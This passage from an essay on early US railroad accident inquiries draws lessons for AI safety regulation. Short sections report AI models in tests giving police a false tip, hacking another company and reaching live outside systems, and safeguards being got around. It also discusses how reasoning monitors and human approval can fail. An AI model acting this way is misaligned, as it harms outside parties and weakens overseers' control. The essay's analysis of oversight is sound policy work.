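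The safety case for block signals was good, though less clear-cut than the Commission suggested. In the two years to July 1906 it classed 160 collisions as prominent, and only 20 of them happened on lines with block signals. Those lines had an eighth of the collisions on about a fifth of the mileage, even though they were generally busier and so would be expected to have more. However, the railroads that could afford signals could also afford better track and staff, so the signals probably don't account for the whole difference.

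Voluntary adoption left large gaps. The 1903 bill was meant to cover almost every line with a daily passenger train by 1909, but in 1911 only about a third of the country's railroad mileage had block signals. A federal board that tested train-control devices recommended a compulsory law in its final report, according to the newspaper story *Report to Commission*. The Interstate Commerce Commission's *Report of the Director of the Bureau of Safety* (1927) describes a line of the St. Louis-San Francisco Railway (the Frisco) that still had no block signals in October 1925, though passenger trains ran on it at 40 to 50 miles an hour. The Frisco had used the telegraph block on other single-track lines since at least 1906.

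### Steel passenger cars

Federal inspectors kept finding that passengers had died in wooden cars. When a Lehigh Valley train derailed at Manchester, New York, on August 25, 1911, two wooden coaches fell 40 feet into the bed of a stream. The Interstate Commerce Commission (1911) reported that most of the 29 people who died had been in those two coaches. One of them had come out of general repairs 13 days earlier and still collapsed completely. (A 40-foot fall could well have killed people in a steel coach too, so this is weaker evidence than it first appears.)

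After a wreck near Eastabuchie, Mississippi, killed nine people, inspectors blamed bad track and two old wooden cars, one of them 26 years old. *Old Cars Cause of Fatal Wreck*, a newspaper summary of their report, says the inspectors wanted the government to enforce the use of steel cars. The Interstate Commerce Commission noted that all five cars of the standing train at Stamford in 1913 were wooden.

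By then railroads had nearly stopped buying wooden cars. *Government Is Doing Much*, a newspaper article by the reporter Raymond W. Pullman, apparently from 1912, put the wooden share of new passenger cars at more than 51 percent in 1909, less than 30 percent in 1910 and 20 percent in 1911. Among cars then under construction it was 7 percent. So the share had fallen by almost half before the first federal accident inquiry.

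The Pennsylvania Railroad led the change, announcing in June 1906 that it would buy only steel cars. By 1912 it owned 2,872 of the country's 6,568 steel cars. The railroad was building tunnels into Manhattan when it made the decision, and was probably influenced by the particular danger of a wooden train burning in a tunnel. Steel cars also appealed to passengers, who could see what they were riding in and had read about people burning to death in wooden wreckage.

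Getting rid of the old cars was much harder. American railroads had about 57,000 passenger cars in 1912. About 44,600 were wooden, not counting another 5,806 with steel underframes. A steel coach cost $12,000 to $15,000, so replacing all the wooden cars would have cost between $535 million and $670 million. Collisions and derailments caused roughly $50 million in property losses from 1907 to 1911, and steel cars could have prevented only a little of that, so the savings would not have come close to covering the cost. The railroads would also have saved on payments to injured passengers, but probably not enough to make up the difference. Steel cars were also harder to heat, and their weight required more power and heavier rails.

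So a reasonable railroad bought steel when it needed a new car and ran its wooden cars until they wore out. Replacing them took a long time even at the Pennsylvania. In the late 1920s, two decades after the company had stopped buying wooden cars, TIME's *Steel Trains* reported that the company had discarded 559 of them in a single year and that its directors had just approved at least $20 million for 595 steel cars to replace the rest. It was still keeping 200 wooden cars for emergencies.

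Congress considered making railroads replace their wooden cars sooner. Raymond Pullman counted six bills that would have required this, with deadlines between July 1915 and January 1918. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Safety on Railroads* (1913) records a hearing on steel-car bills that December. Congress was still holding hearings more than ten years later. The Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce's *Safety of passengers and employees on railroads* (1924) concerns a narrower bill to prohibit wooden cars "under certain circumstances", and the same committee's report *Safety of passengers on railroads* concerns another bill with that aim.

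The railroads' progress was a good argument against a law. Pullman expected the wooden car to disappear within a few years "whether legislation is enacted or not". The Commission conceded that railroads were building steel cars as promptly as possible, according to *Train Dangers in America*, a newspaper report on the 1911 accident figures. Pullman's forecast was about right for new cars but far too hopeful about the old ones. When a train derailed at Victoria, Mississippi, in October 1925, it included a wooden day coach between two all-steel cars, and the steel sleeping car behind the coach crushed its rear.

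The government did better as a customer. From 1916 it required all cars in the railway mail service to have steel bodies or steel underframes, built to plans it had approved. Railroads that wanted to carry the mail therefore had an incentive to comply that accident reports could not provide.

### Broken rails

Block signals and steel cars were known remedies that cost money, but nobody was sure what to recommend for broken rails. The investigators' main contribution there was to identify the problem.

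The rail that broke at Manchester had two kinds of defect, one of which was piping, a seam of slag left in the steel at the mill. In December 1910 a division engineer on the Lehigh Valley had told his staff to watch more carefully for defective rails in cold weather, and four days later a supervisor warned his foremen that piped rails were still turning up in the main tracks. In April 1911 workers shortened the rail that later broke, drilled new bolt holes near the cut end and put it back in the track. The Interstate Commerce Commission concluded that the piping must have been visible on the cut surface and in the holes, so somebody should have rejected the rail then.

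The other defect was harder to deal with. James Howard, an engineer at the federal Bureau of Standards who later worked for the Commission, found transverse fissures, cracks that ran across the rail and started inside its head, the thick upper part that the wheels run on. Howard (1917), in *Transverse Fissures In Steel Rails*, described a dark oval spot on the broken surface that marked where the fracture began. A fissure is bright and silvery until it reaches the outside of the rail and air darkens it. Before that, a track inspector can't see anything wrong.

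Broken rails caused 249 derailments in 1911, more than three times as many as in 1902. Howard thought locomotives had become too heavy for the steel. Each driving wheel on the two engines at Manchester carried about 25,000 pounds. Steel that easily survives a load once can crack after many repetitions, and a small change in the load greatly changes how many repetitions it can take. In one laboratory test that Howard described, steel stressed to 40,000 pounds per square inch lasted more than 300 times as long as steel stressed to 45,000, and it still hadn't broken.

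The obvious advice was to reduce the weight on each wheel, and the chief inspector suggested it, with little confidence, in his report on Manchester. The railroads had good reason to decline it. They moved more freight per worker by running heavier trains, and according to McChord, the average train carried 383 tons in 1911, up from 184 in 1893. Howard himself wrote in 1927 that wheel loads light enough to give rails unlimited life would be too light to consider.

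The chief inspector's main recommendation was a complete study of rails, from the furnace to the track, including whether the tests at steel mills could detect bad rails and how much stress the new locomotives put on the track. McChord later said existing specifications were inadequate because the standard drop test, in which a weight falls on a sample of rail, could not reveal serious interior defects.

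Railroads tended to blame the steel makers for fissures, but the mills could reply that they had met the specifications and that the railroads were running heavier engines than the rails could bear. A lot of money depended on the answer. The mills would have to change how they made rails if they were at fault, but if the loads were the cause, the railroads would have to buy stronger rails or give up some of the savings from heavy trains. The historian Mark Aldrich's *The Peril of the Broken Rail* (1999) follows the railroads, the steel companies and rail technology from 1900 to 1945, which gives some idea of how long it took to sort this out.

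The 1925 derailment at Victoria killed 21 people, and the Commission called it the worst accident from a transverse fissure since Manchester. The broken rail had been in the track for six and a half years and contained at least seven fissures. The fissure where the rail first broke covered more than half the cross-section of the rail's head.

Howard then tested 11 more rails from the wreck by hitting them with a hammer. One of them also had fissures, and it came from the same heat, or furnace batch, as the broken rail. This is only weak evidence that something had gone wrong at the mill, because 5 of the 11 rails came from that heat, so a match would have happened by chance almost half the time.

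The Interstate Commerce Commission's Bureau of Safety also tried to settle the dispute directly. It sent leading railroads and steel mills a questionnaire about how fissures form, tabulated the replies and discussed them with both sides at joint meetings. The Commission reported that the two sides agreed on more than people had assumed. Neither had found foreign material at the starting points of fissures, or anything unusual in the structure of the steel around them. No one could name a manufacturing condition that caused fissures, and Howard concluded there was no reason to hold the mills responsible.

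This conclusion was mostly wrong, partly because the Bureau had asked companies to name a responsible manufacturing condition "omitting consideration of shattered zones", meaning areas of small cracks inside the rail. In the 1930s, joint research funded by the railroads and rail makers traced most transverse fissures to these cracks. The cracks formed as a new rail cooled, because hydrogen could not escape from the steel in time, and heavy wheels later made them grow. Mills learned to prevent them by cooling rails slowly.

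Howard had seen a shattered zone in the second fissured rail from Victoria, but he attributed it to wheel loads because of its position. He had some grounds for this, since a New York Central rail he examined had the beginnings of a fissure and no cracks from cooling. Still, it was unwise to leave the main rival explanation out of a question meant to test it.

Railroads could find fissures before anyone knew how to prevent them. In 1923 or early 1924 the inventor Elmer Sperry demonstrated a device that detected hidden cracks by measuring a rail's electrical resistance. He expected it to find a fissure covering 15 percent of the rail's head, which was smaller than any known to have started a derailment. The railroads showed little interest for about three years, then paid for a machine that could test full-size rails.

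*Sperry Rail Service* (2014), a short account on a Frisco history website, dates the first commercial testing to November 14, 1928, on the Wabash Railroad. The Frisco was using the service by July 1933, nearly eight years after the wreck at Victoria.

The 21 deaths at Victoria would probably have happened even without the three-year delay. After the railroads put up the money, getting a working service took roughly another two years. If they had started right after Sperry's demonstration, the first machine might have been running by late 1925 or in 1926, with a whole country's track to test. The delay may have led to deaths elsewhere, though.

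### How companies influenced the advice

Railroads that declined advice mainly cited cost, often rightly. They also had fair doubts about some of the equipment. On a single-track line, a railroad with automatic signals still needed timetable rules and dispatchers' orders, so it had to pay for the new system and keep most of the old one. In 1907 the Commission itself declined to recommend automatic train control until somebody had tested it properly.

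Withholding results was less defensible. For the 1907 study, the Commission asked railroads whether block signals had saved money and reduced collisions. Many managers said their records were incomplete, and some surely were. But the Commission suspected that certain companies were hiding how often they let a second train into an occupied section, a practice that undermined the whole system. Companies that hold the best evidence about a remedy can make its benefits look uncertain by withholding that evidence.

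It is harder to say how much lobbying mattered. The block-signal bills kept failing, but bills can also fail because Congress is busy or the case for them is weak. In 1907 the Commission wrote that the only argument against a compulsory law was that many railroads were making "fair progress" without one.

The argument was strong because it was true. The Commission answered that companies already making progress had nothing to fear from a mild law, and that the others needed some compulsion. This seems right, because a law matters mainly for the worst railroads, and the progress of the best is little evidence of what the worst will do.

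Trade associations sometimes helped. The coupler law of 1893 let the American Railway Association, which represented the railroads, choose a standard height for the drawbars that joined cars. The association acted so quickly that the Commission could announce the standard a month after the law passed. The companies' interests matched the public's in this case, since cars traveled all over the country and had to fit each other. Several states had earlier passed their own coupler laws, but railroads had responded with incompatible designs.

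The 1907 study recommended compulsory block signals even though two industry experts did most of its technical work: B. B. Adams, an editor of the Railroad Gazette, and C. C. Anthony, the supervisor of signals at the Pennsylvania Railroad. The Pennsylvania already used block signals widely, so a law would have been less expensive for it than for its competitors.

Around 1912 many large railroads also set up safety committees under the slogan "Safety first". McChord thought they had great potential, and they may well have prevented injuries by getting employees to talk about hazards. They were also cheap. Because they could not buy equipment such as signals, they put most of the burden of change on the workers, for example by reminding flagmen to walk farther back.

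### What to expect from AI developers

These cases suggest when an AI developer will follow advice it can legally refuse. The predictions below are rough because they rest on only three cases from one industry.

Developers will probably act quickly when a change is cheap and customers want it. There is already some evidence of this. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that it had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that government testers had found a way around its safeguards, and that it had redesigned the safeguards instead of just patching the flaw. Both companies chose which findings to describe, so these examples probably show them in a favorable light. The flaws were also ones that customers would obviously want fixed, much as a railroad's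 customers would want block signals on a crowded main line.

Developers will be harder to persuade to protect the AI equivalent of a branch line, such as an old or cheap model or a system that only their own staff use, because they have less to gain from adding safeguards there. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from one of Anthropic's smaller models during an internal exercise. An investigator should ask where a safeguard is missing as well as whether the company has one, because the Frisco could truthfully have said that it used block signals.

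Advice that would slow a company down or delay a release is more like the advice to reduce wheel loads. Developers will resist it, sometimes rightly. An investigator can improve the odds of adoption by looking for another way to get the same benefit, as when railroads would not give up heavy engines but did pay for detector cars.

Companies also respond more to their own accidents than to other people's. Some railroads adopted block signals only after a collision on their own tracks, though they could have read about dozens elsewhere. Similarly, OpenAI asked California for a stronger reporting law after its own models had hacked another company. Publishing one developer's failure may therefore not teach the rest. Investigators could help by explaining in each report how other developers can check for the same flaw, since managers can easily assume that another company's accident could not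 happen at their own.

The evidence on threats of legislation is mixed. Railroads rapidly switched to buying steel cars while Congress was considering bills to require them, and the bills may have encouraged this. But the Pennsylvania Railroad had made its decision years earlier, and passengers already wanted steel cars. Members of Congress had been introducing bills on block signals since 1905, and the mileage covered by the signals grew at about the same rate throughout. A threat that is repeated every year and never carried out probably loses most of its effect.

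Voluntary measures, such as the October 2026 federal practices for AI agents, may work well while companies expect a binding law to follow. To tell whether they are working, someone would have to record which companies adopt each practice, as the Commission counted miles of block signals. Otherwise, a few careful developers could make the whole industry appear to be making fair progress.

The government could also use its position as a customer. It got safer mail cars by setting conditions for railroads that carried the mail, while broader bills to require steel cars stalled in Congress. An agency that buys AI systems could likewise require its suppliers to adopt an investigator's recommendations. This would not affect developers that do no business with the government, but a company that builds a safeguard for one large customer may find it easiest to provide it to all its customers.

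Some AI failures will resemble transverse fissures in that nobody will know their cause. Investigators then can't recommend a cure, and they should say so. They can still describe the failure precisely enough for others to recognize it, collect cases from several companies and call for research. The railroads got a working detector about 17 years after Manchester, and a good way to prevent fissures only after that. AI research moves much faster, but developers may still learn to detect a failure before they can prevent it. Joint research with companies is useful here, as long as the companies can't exclude an explanation before the research begins. If developers blame users' prompts and the businesses that run the models blame training, investigators need to test both explanations.

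Old systems may be the most stubborn problem. Railroads had almost stopped buying wooden cars by 1912 but were still carrying passengers in them in 1925. AI developers replace their models far more often than railroads replaced cars, so advice about the next model could take effect within months, but customers may keep using an older model because they have built products around it. If a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with a copy can keep running it indefinitely. An investigator should therefore ask how many of a company's new models have a safeguard and how many people still use the old models without it.

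## What changed when the Commission could order train control

For the first decade of its accident inquiries, the Commission could only advise railroads to install safety equipment. Congress gave it the power to order installation in 1920, and in 1922 it ordered 49 large railroads to install automatic train control. They eventually installed far more of it than they had when the Commission could only advise them. It is much less clear whether the Commission ordered the right equipment.

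### The device and the years of advice

A block signal shows an engineman that he must stop, but the train keeps going if he misses it. Automatic train control links the signal to the brakes. In the ramp type, a metal shoe on the locomotive slides over a ramp beside the track, and if the signal is at stop, the contact applies the brakes. Inductive types do this magnetically, without contact. Most types work only at fixed points, but continuous types pick up a current from the rails, so a warning can reach the locomotive anywhere in the block.

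An automatic train stop halts the train. A speed control slows it to a set speed and then lets the engineman continue. Both can fail by stopping a train for no reason, which wastes time, or by giving a "false clear", which lets a train proceed into danger.

Railroads tried train control devices early but did little with them. Eck's *The Development of Automatic Train Control* mentions trials on two main-line railroads in 1902 and 1908 that never went beyond the test sections. According to *Report to Commission*, the federal board that studied train control wanted railroads to be told that they had to develop the train stop. In December 1920 the Commission asked every railroad what it had installed. Eleven companies, most of them electric lines in or near cities, reported a device in use. Inspectors then observed three steam railroads, which had equipped a total of 149 miles of line, according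 to Railway Signal Engineer's *Final Train Control Order Issued by I. C. C* (1922).

Over roughly the same period, from 1911 to 1924, railroads added almost 30,000 miles of block signals without a federal order. Signals let them run more trains, which train control usually did not.

### The 1920 law and the orders

The Transportation Act of 1920 gave the Commission the power to order any railroad, after an investigation, to install train control "or other safety devices" on all or part of its lines. The Commission wrote the specifications and had to give at least two years' notice. John Esch, one of the law's two main authors, had argued for compulsory block signals for years in the House, and then became one of the commissioners who applied the law.

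| Date | What the Commission decided | Railroads affected | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 13, 1922 | Equip at least one full passenger division | 49, each with annual revenue of $25 million or more | January 1, 1925 |
| January 14, 1924 | Equip a second division, or a first one for newly named railroads | 47 of the original 49, and 45 others | February 1, 1926 |
| July 18, 1924 | Suspend the January order for the newly named railroads; let enginemen override a train stop | 42 (it had already excused the other 3) | None |
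| November 26, 1928 | Order no further installations | All | None |

The first order was a large trial as much as a mandate. Each company had to equip only a division, the stretch of line that a passenger locomotive normally covered in one run. A division was often 100 miles or more, but it was a small part of the company's system. Each company could also choose among several types of device.

The Commission issued the second order, printed in *Train Control Ordered on 92 Roads* (1924), almost a year before the first deadline. At that point no railroad had finished a full division, apart from those that had started before 1922. The Commission was requiring roughly twice as much equipment before the trial had shown how well the first batch would work.

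### Counting the collisions

The Commission justified the first order with its own investigation files. Its 1922 report cited 80 collisions from 1911 to March 1922 in which enginemen had failed to see or obey automatic signals. Those collisions killed 416 people. The files were good evidence for the order because they documented a specific failure that better signals alone had not fixed.

Ellis's December 1924 paper, *Wrecks Preventable by Train Control*, uses a different list. He says the order referred to 181 accidents that the Commission had investigated from January 1918 to June 1921. Ellis was secretary of the train control committee of the American Railway Association, the railroads' trade body, though he said the analysis was his own.

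Ellis went through the investigation reports and excluded accidents that train control could not, or should not, be credited with preventing. He removed 15 on electric lines, which worked differently, and 37 more involving such things as runaway cars, failed brakes, yards, or wreckage thrown in front of a train. That left 127 collisions, with 412 deaths by his count.

The collisions in his table add up to 179, not 181, and his figure of 412 deaths seems to omit 19 collisions that he could not classify, although his figure of 127 includes them. Including them raises the death toll to 495. The error favored his side of the argument, but it looks like an honest mistake, since anyone with the table could find it.

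Even with the slip, the railroads' own representative had conceded that train control might have prevented 70 percent of the accidents on the list. He could still argue that it would prevent few accidents because he then measured its benefit against all railroad deaths. From 1918 to 1922, collisions of every kind caused only about 5.5 percent of deaths among people other than trespassers. Ellis estimated that train control might have saved 136 lives a year, about 3 percent of those deaths.

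Someone deciding whether to spend money on the device needs both a count of investigated collisions, which tests whether the device would work against the hazard it was built for, and that hazard's share of all deaths, which shows how much it matters.

The 70 percent figure is probably much too high, though. Of the 160 head-on and rear-end collisions in Ellis's table, 109 happened on lines without automatic signals. A railroad would normally have had to install signals there before adding train control, and the signals alone might have prevented many of the collisions. The other counts in the table below come from Ellis's summary of a British inquiry and from *I. C. C. Modifies Train Control Order* (1924), which prints the views of the Commission and one of its members, Frank McManamy.

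| Who counted | Accidents examined | Accidents that train control might have prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ellis, 1918 to mid-1921 | 181 | 127 (70 percent) |
| British committee, 1911 to 1921 | 193 | 71 (37 percent) |
| McManamy, 1921 to 1923 | 172 | 34, from failure to observe signals (20 percent) |
| The Commission, 1911 to March 1924 | 557 | 107, from missed or disobeyed automatic signals (19 percent) |

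The two lowest figures are the best guide to what train control could add to a line that already had signals. Their close agreement is reassuring, although both came from the same agency's files. The Commission said only that the devices would very probably have prevented "many" of the 557.

### Was the equipment ready?

At the hearings in March 1922, a committee representing most of the 49 railroads argued that no device was yet developed enough to justify an order. The Commission had better evidence than usual on this point, because its inspectors and the railroads' own had jointly observed three ramp systems in operation.

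Locomotives passed the ramps almost 660,000 times. The devices stopped trains correctly 945 times. They also made 832 unwanted stops, although faults in the signals caused about half of those.

There were also 15 false clears, or one for every 44,000 passes. Most of those passes gave the devices no chance to fail this way, because a false clear can happen only when there is a reason to stop or slow down. The devices correctly enforced a stop or caution about 3,000 times, so they missed roughly one danger in 200. They were still a very good backup for an attentive engineman, but a poor substitute for his attention.

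The devices improved with use. In mid-1921, Chicago & Eastern Illinois locomotives averaged 2,208 miles on the equipped line for each stop caused by a device fault; in March 1922 they averaged 7,909, according to Railway Signal Engineer's *Automatic Train Control Hearing Is Concluded at Washington* (1922). This record supports the Commission's argument that railroads would find and fix defects only by running the equipment, as they had with air brakes and automatic couplers.

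Most railroads then refused to buy the type that the Commission had tested. They objected that the shoe hit the ramp hard at high speed and that dragging parts of a train could damage the equipment. These concerns were reasonable, but the continuous inductive systems that many companies chose instead were more complicated and less proven. Esch complained that railroads were making the order more expensive than necessary. The Rock Island installed a ramp system on 165 miles of double track and 102 locomotives for about $1,400 a mile. The Pennsylvania spent about $6,100 a mile developing and installing a continuous system on one branch, then decided not to install it anywhere else.

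### What a life cost, and what else the money could buy

The Commission pointed out that collisions were expensive too. The New Haven had paid $412,210 in death and injury claims for the 1913 wreck at North Haven, enough to equip almost 290 miles of line at the Rock Island's price. But a railroad could not know in advance where such a wreck would happen, and most of its lines would never have one.

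By a rough calculation, even a perfect train stop would have cost about $176,000 in upkeep for each life saved. In the two years to March 1924, the Commission investigated 27 collisions in which enginemen missed or disobeyed automatic signals, on about 41,500 miles of line. At that rate, a line as long as the Chicago & Eastern Illinois's equipped section would have one such collision every 29 years. Upkeep of the train stop there cost about $19,000 a year, or $555,000 over 29 years, and an average collision of this kind killed about three people.

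A. H. Rudd, the Pennsylvania Railroad's chief signal engineer, valued a passenger's life at $100,000 in a speech reported in *A. H. Rudd Discusses Train Control at Philadelphia Engineers' Club*. By that standard, the device was too expensive for an average line. But each collision also injured about 21 people and wrecked equipment, and busy lines had more collisions than quiet ones. The device was therefore probably worth its cost on the busiest lines but not on many others.

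Rudd's estimate favored the railroads. He said train control might save 15 passengers a year, but he left out employees. His figures imply that about 134 people died in collisions in 1923, only 9 of them passengers.

The railroads' best argument was that the same money would save more people elsewhere. At another round of Commission hearings in April 1928, they could point to highway crossings, where 2,371 people had died in 1927, while train accidents had killed 10 passengers. The Louisville & Nashville said that it could equip 1.55 miles with block signals for the price of one mile of train control, and the Union Pacific said that paying for train control had delayed its installation of signals, according to Railway Signaling's *Signal and Train Control Hearing Ends* (1928).

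In 1922 the Commission had answered that train control would still be necessary after railroads had finished all these other improvements. That may have been true, but it did not settle which work should come first. A fairer answer would have been that railroads might not spend the money on crossings if the Commission excused them from installing train control. Over eight years they had spent $323.7 million on safety equipment, only $22.4 million of it on the ordered train control, so the orders can't have displaced much other spending overall.

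It seems odd that the Commission did not use its new power in the 1920s to order block signals, which it had long wanted Congress to make compulsory. The 1920 law covered them, but the Commission waited until 1947 to require them widely, on lines with fast trains. Rudd said in 1925 that he knew of no case where the Commission had ordered a block system "on a foot of territory". About half the mileage that carried passenger trains still had no block signals, and 103 of the 172 collisions in McManamy's count happened on lines without them.

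The Commission may have seen no need to order block signals because railroads were already installing them, though mainly on busy lines, where the signals paid for themselves. In October 1925 the Commission ordered the Great Northern to put train control on 106 miles of line in Montana. McManamy and two other commissioners dissented, and McManamy said that extending the railroad's block signals would clearly provide more safety for the same money.

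### The override

The hardest technical argument was over an override lever, then called a permissive feature or forestaller, that would let an alert engineman prevent the automatic braking and carry on under the ordinary rules. Many enginemen and managers wanted it, but in 1922 the Commission prohibited it for train stops, because train stops were meant to take the engineman's judgment out of an emergency.

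In July 1924 the Commission reversed itself and allowed an override of the automatic stop. Operating managers almost unanimously wanted the override, and employee representatives agreed with them that an automatic stop could be unsafe for a long freight train. Esch dissented, joined by McChord and one other commissioner, arguing that the override defeated the purpose of the device.

McManamy replied that the Commission had never investigated a collision caused by the override, although the Chicago & Eastern Illinois had used it since 1914 and the Chesapeake & Ohio since 1917. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two lines had only about 126 equipped miles between them. At the average rate for lines with automatic signals, they would have had fewer than one collision from a missed signal in that time even without train control.

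A collision near Paradise, Pennsylvania, on November 25, 1923, shows why the type of train control mattered. A freight engineman named Huff passed a signal that allowed him to enter an occupied block at up to 10 miles an hour. He understood the signal and had seen the train ahead, but he hit it at an estimated 25 or 30 miles an hour, and one employee died. The Commission's safety chief reported that an adequate train control system would have prevented the collision. A speed control would have done so, but a train stop with the override probably would not, because Huff was alert and could have pulled the lever and driven on.

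By January 1926, 31 of the 45 railroads still under the first order had chosen the train stop, and 14 had chosen speed control. The investigation report had supported "train control" in general, but the train stop would have made no difference in Huff's case.

Rudd also worried that enginemen would come to depend on the device. If it failed while they were relying on it, he said, the danger would be greater than with no device. He also expected some enginemen to use the override out of habit. The Atlantic Coast Line tried to prevent this by fitting one lever for the engineman and another for the fireman.

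### What the orders achieved

Even under orders, the railroads installed train control slowly. By the first deadline, only the Santa Fe had a full division ready, apart from the three railroads with older systems. A year later, 24 of the 45 railroads had finished, according to *Train Control Progress in 1925* (1926).

The 1924 rule change, which made the Commission's requirements easier to meet, caused some of the delay. Esch had warned that railroads might demand another two years' notice because the specifications had changed, but McManamy had seen no legal basis for that. The Delaware & Hudson sued, and in May 1925 a federal court in New York upheld the order as constitutional but protected the company from prosecution until July 1926, two years after the change. For this railroad, the change delayed enforcement by 18 months.

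In its decision of November 1928, listed in the Interstate Commerce Commission's *Train-control devices* (1928), the Commission considered that its earlier orders had done their job of developing train control, according to The New Zealand Railways Magazine's *Twenty Years of Automatic Signalling* (1929). New automatic signals fell from 5,127 miles in 1927 to 3,121 in 1928, which the article attributes to the wait for this decision. If that is right, even the possibility of another order slowed a remedy that everyone agreed was useful.

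The historian Mark Aldrich wrote about the episode in an article, *Combating the Collision Horror* (1993), and again in a 2006 book. According to the summary of the book in *Death Rode the Rails, Indeed* (2020), Aldrich found that railroads had spent $26 million by 1930 to equip more than 15,000 miles of track with train control, with essentially no effect on the safety record and no gain in productivity. During the Depression, many railroads got permission to cut back the equipment or remove it.

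The national record could hardly have shown a benefit, however, because the expected change was too small to see among thousands of annual deaths. Missed automatic signals were killing about 42 people a year, and train control covered a little over a fifth of the track with automatic signals. Perfect equipment would have saved around nine people a year on lines with average traffic, but the Commission chose busy lines, where it would have saved somewhat more. The New Haven testified in 1928 that it had no record of train control preventing an accident, but accident investigations don't cover accidents that were prevented. Somebody would have had to record each time the device stopped a train whose engineman had missed a signal.

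The order did have one useful result that its authors had not aimed at. The same technology could show the signal inside the locomotive's cab, where fog and smoke did not hide it. On the Illinois Central, 59 enginemen swore that these cab signals were safer than signals beside the track and helped trains move faster. Cab signals outlasted many of the train stops. Nonetheless, the Commission at one point refused to let the Illinois Central replace its train stops and two-indication cab signals with newer block signals on 122 miles of line, as *Train Control Petition Denied by I. C. C* reported. The employees had opposed the change, so it may have been the right decision, but it shows how an order can keep equipment in place after the company has found something it prefers. (In 2008 Congress required positive train control, a modern electronic successor, and Ellig, an economist, found no analysis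 of the alternatives in its hearings or reports.)

### Ordering a device or ordering a result

McManamy thought that railroads should choose their own equipment and that the Commission's interest should be "concentrated upon results". The orders only partly followed this approach, because they let a railroad choose the type of train control but did not let it substitute another measure that would save more lives.

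An order that specifies a result is hard to enforce when the bad result is rare. If the Commission had just prohibited collisions from missed signals, a railroad with 105 miles of line could have done nothing for decades and appeared to comply. A better order would have required a result that inspectors could test. For example, it could have required a train that passed a stop signal to halt before it reached the train ahead. Inspectors could have run a locomotive past a signal and measured where it stopped, and the railroad could have used ramps, magnets or anything else that worked.

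AI regulators will face the same choice once investigators have found a pattern. The false police tip, the visa applications and the access to outside systems in January 2026 all began with a test or practice task in which a model could reach live systems. A file of such cases could support a binding rule, but lawmakers would still have to work out which safeguard to name in it.

Suppose every company had to use a second model that reads an agent's reasoning text and halts the agent if it plans something forbidden. That might be a good safeguard today. But if later models' reasoning text became a less reliable guide to their actions, companies would still have to maintain the monitor, and some would treat it as proof that they had done enough. A rule that an agent under test must not be able to change anything outside the test would instead let companies replace the monitor. Inspectors could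 check compliance by having agents try to get out of the test thousands of times, which is much easier than staging thousands of near-collisions between trains.

Companies can prepare for a test they know is coming, so inspectors would have to keep some of their tests secret. Inspectors should also measure the share of harmful actions that a monitor misses, because a monitor that misses only one in 44,000 of all actions may still miss one in 200 of the harmful ones.

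Human approval needs the same scrutiny, because it is the AI version of the override. A rule could require a person to approve every risky action an agent proposes. Someone who approves 300 requests a day may start approving them from habit, much as Rudd feared enginemen would use the override. An inspector could test for this by planting a few bad requests and counting how many the person catches.

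A rule that names a device is still sometimes better than a performance test. When a safeguard is cheap and proven, as the automatic coupler was by 1893, such a rule is easier to understand and enforce, especially for small companies. When the safeguard is immature, a regulator could require a limited trial, as the Commission did in 1922, and wait for the results before ordering more. The law should also let the regulator relax a specification without restarting the notice period, because having to restart it would give the regulator a reason to keep a bad rule.

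## Measuring whether investigations made railroads safer

Railroad work became much less deadly after Congress passed the Accident Reports Act. From 1902 to 1910, about 2.3 of every 1,000 railroad employees died at work each year. From 1923 to 1931 the figure was below 0.8, a fall of 68 percent. Federal investigators started work near the beginning of that decline, but the timing doesn't show that they caused it. Most of the avoided deaths were of kinds they rarely investigated, and several other things that affect safety changed in the same years.

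### Death rates before and after 1910

The rates below come from dividing the deaths in the *Historical Industry and Safety Overview* by the size of the workforce.

| Year | Employee deaths per 1,000 employees | Passenger deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1902 | 2.35 | 271 |
| 1907 | 2.52 | 571 |
| 1908 | 1.75 | 337 |
| 1910 | 2.22 | 441 |
| 1923 | 0.98 | 102 |
| 1927 | 0.79 | 56 |
| 1931 | 0.48 | 30 |

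The death rate among railroad employees had barely changed in the years before it started to drop. The historian Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, puts it at 2.67 per 1,000 in 1889 and 2.50 in 1901.

The size of the drop in deaths depends on the starting year. Deaths fell sharply in business slumps, when railroads ran fewer trains and had fewer inexperienced workers. Between 1920 and 1921, for example, deaths among people other than trespassers fell by 27 percent. Comparing two busy years is fairer. The employee death rate fell 61 percent between 1907 and 1923, both busy years, but only 44 percent if the comparison starts in the slump of 1908.

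Even the fairer comparison probably overstates the improvement a little, because employees worked shorter hours in the 1920s and so spent less time in danger. Injury figures are not a reliable measure of the change. Ellis reported one injury for every 35 employees in 1889 and one for every 14 in 1922, but thought that more detailed reporting of minor accidents might explain part of the increase.

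Ellis gives one passenger death for every 1.5 million journeys in 1889 and one for every 4.9 million in 1922, a 69 percent drop in risk per journey. Deaths per passenger-mile would be a better measure, since a long journey is more dangerous than a short one. Figures for only these two years also can't show how much of the improvement came after 1910.

Comparing short periods is worse. July to September 1911 was the first full quarter in which federal inspectors investigated wrecks. Train accidents killed 201 people in those months, 120 fewer than in the same quarter of 1910, according to *Persons Killed in Accidents*, a newspaper summary of the Commission's bulletin. Deaths fell 37 percent even though the quarter included the Manchester derailment, which killed 29, but the number of people injured rose by 391. The inspectors can hardly have caused the fall in deaths, because they had only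 begun work in June.

### How many deaths the inquiries could have prevented

From 1907 to 1911, an average of 3,735 railroad employees and passengers died each year, about 833 of them in collisions and derailments. Most of the others died one at a time, for example by falling from a car or stepping in front of an engine. The inspectors concentrated on train wrecks, so they could have done little to prevent those deaths.

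Deaths of employees and passengers averaged 1,357 a year from 1923 to 1931, which was 2,378 fewer than before. Even if railroads had eliminated every death in a collision or derailment, and the inquiries deserved all the credit, that would have explained only 833 of the 2,378, or 35 percent. At least 65 percent of the improvement therefore came from fewer deaths in other kinds of accident.

Railroads did not eliminate those deaths, of course. Ellis's figures for people other than trespassers show how they changed after the First World War:

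| Year | Deaths in collisions | Deaths in derailments | Deaths from other causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1918 | 499 | 290 | 5,242 |
| 1919 | 238 | 175 | 4,012 |
| 1920 | 253 | 194 | 4,345 |
| 1921 | 130 | 132 | 3,253 |
| 1922 | 183 | 154 | 3,558 |

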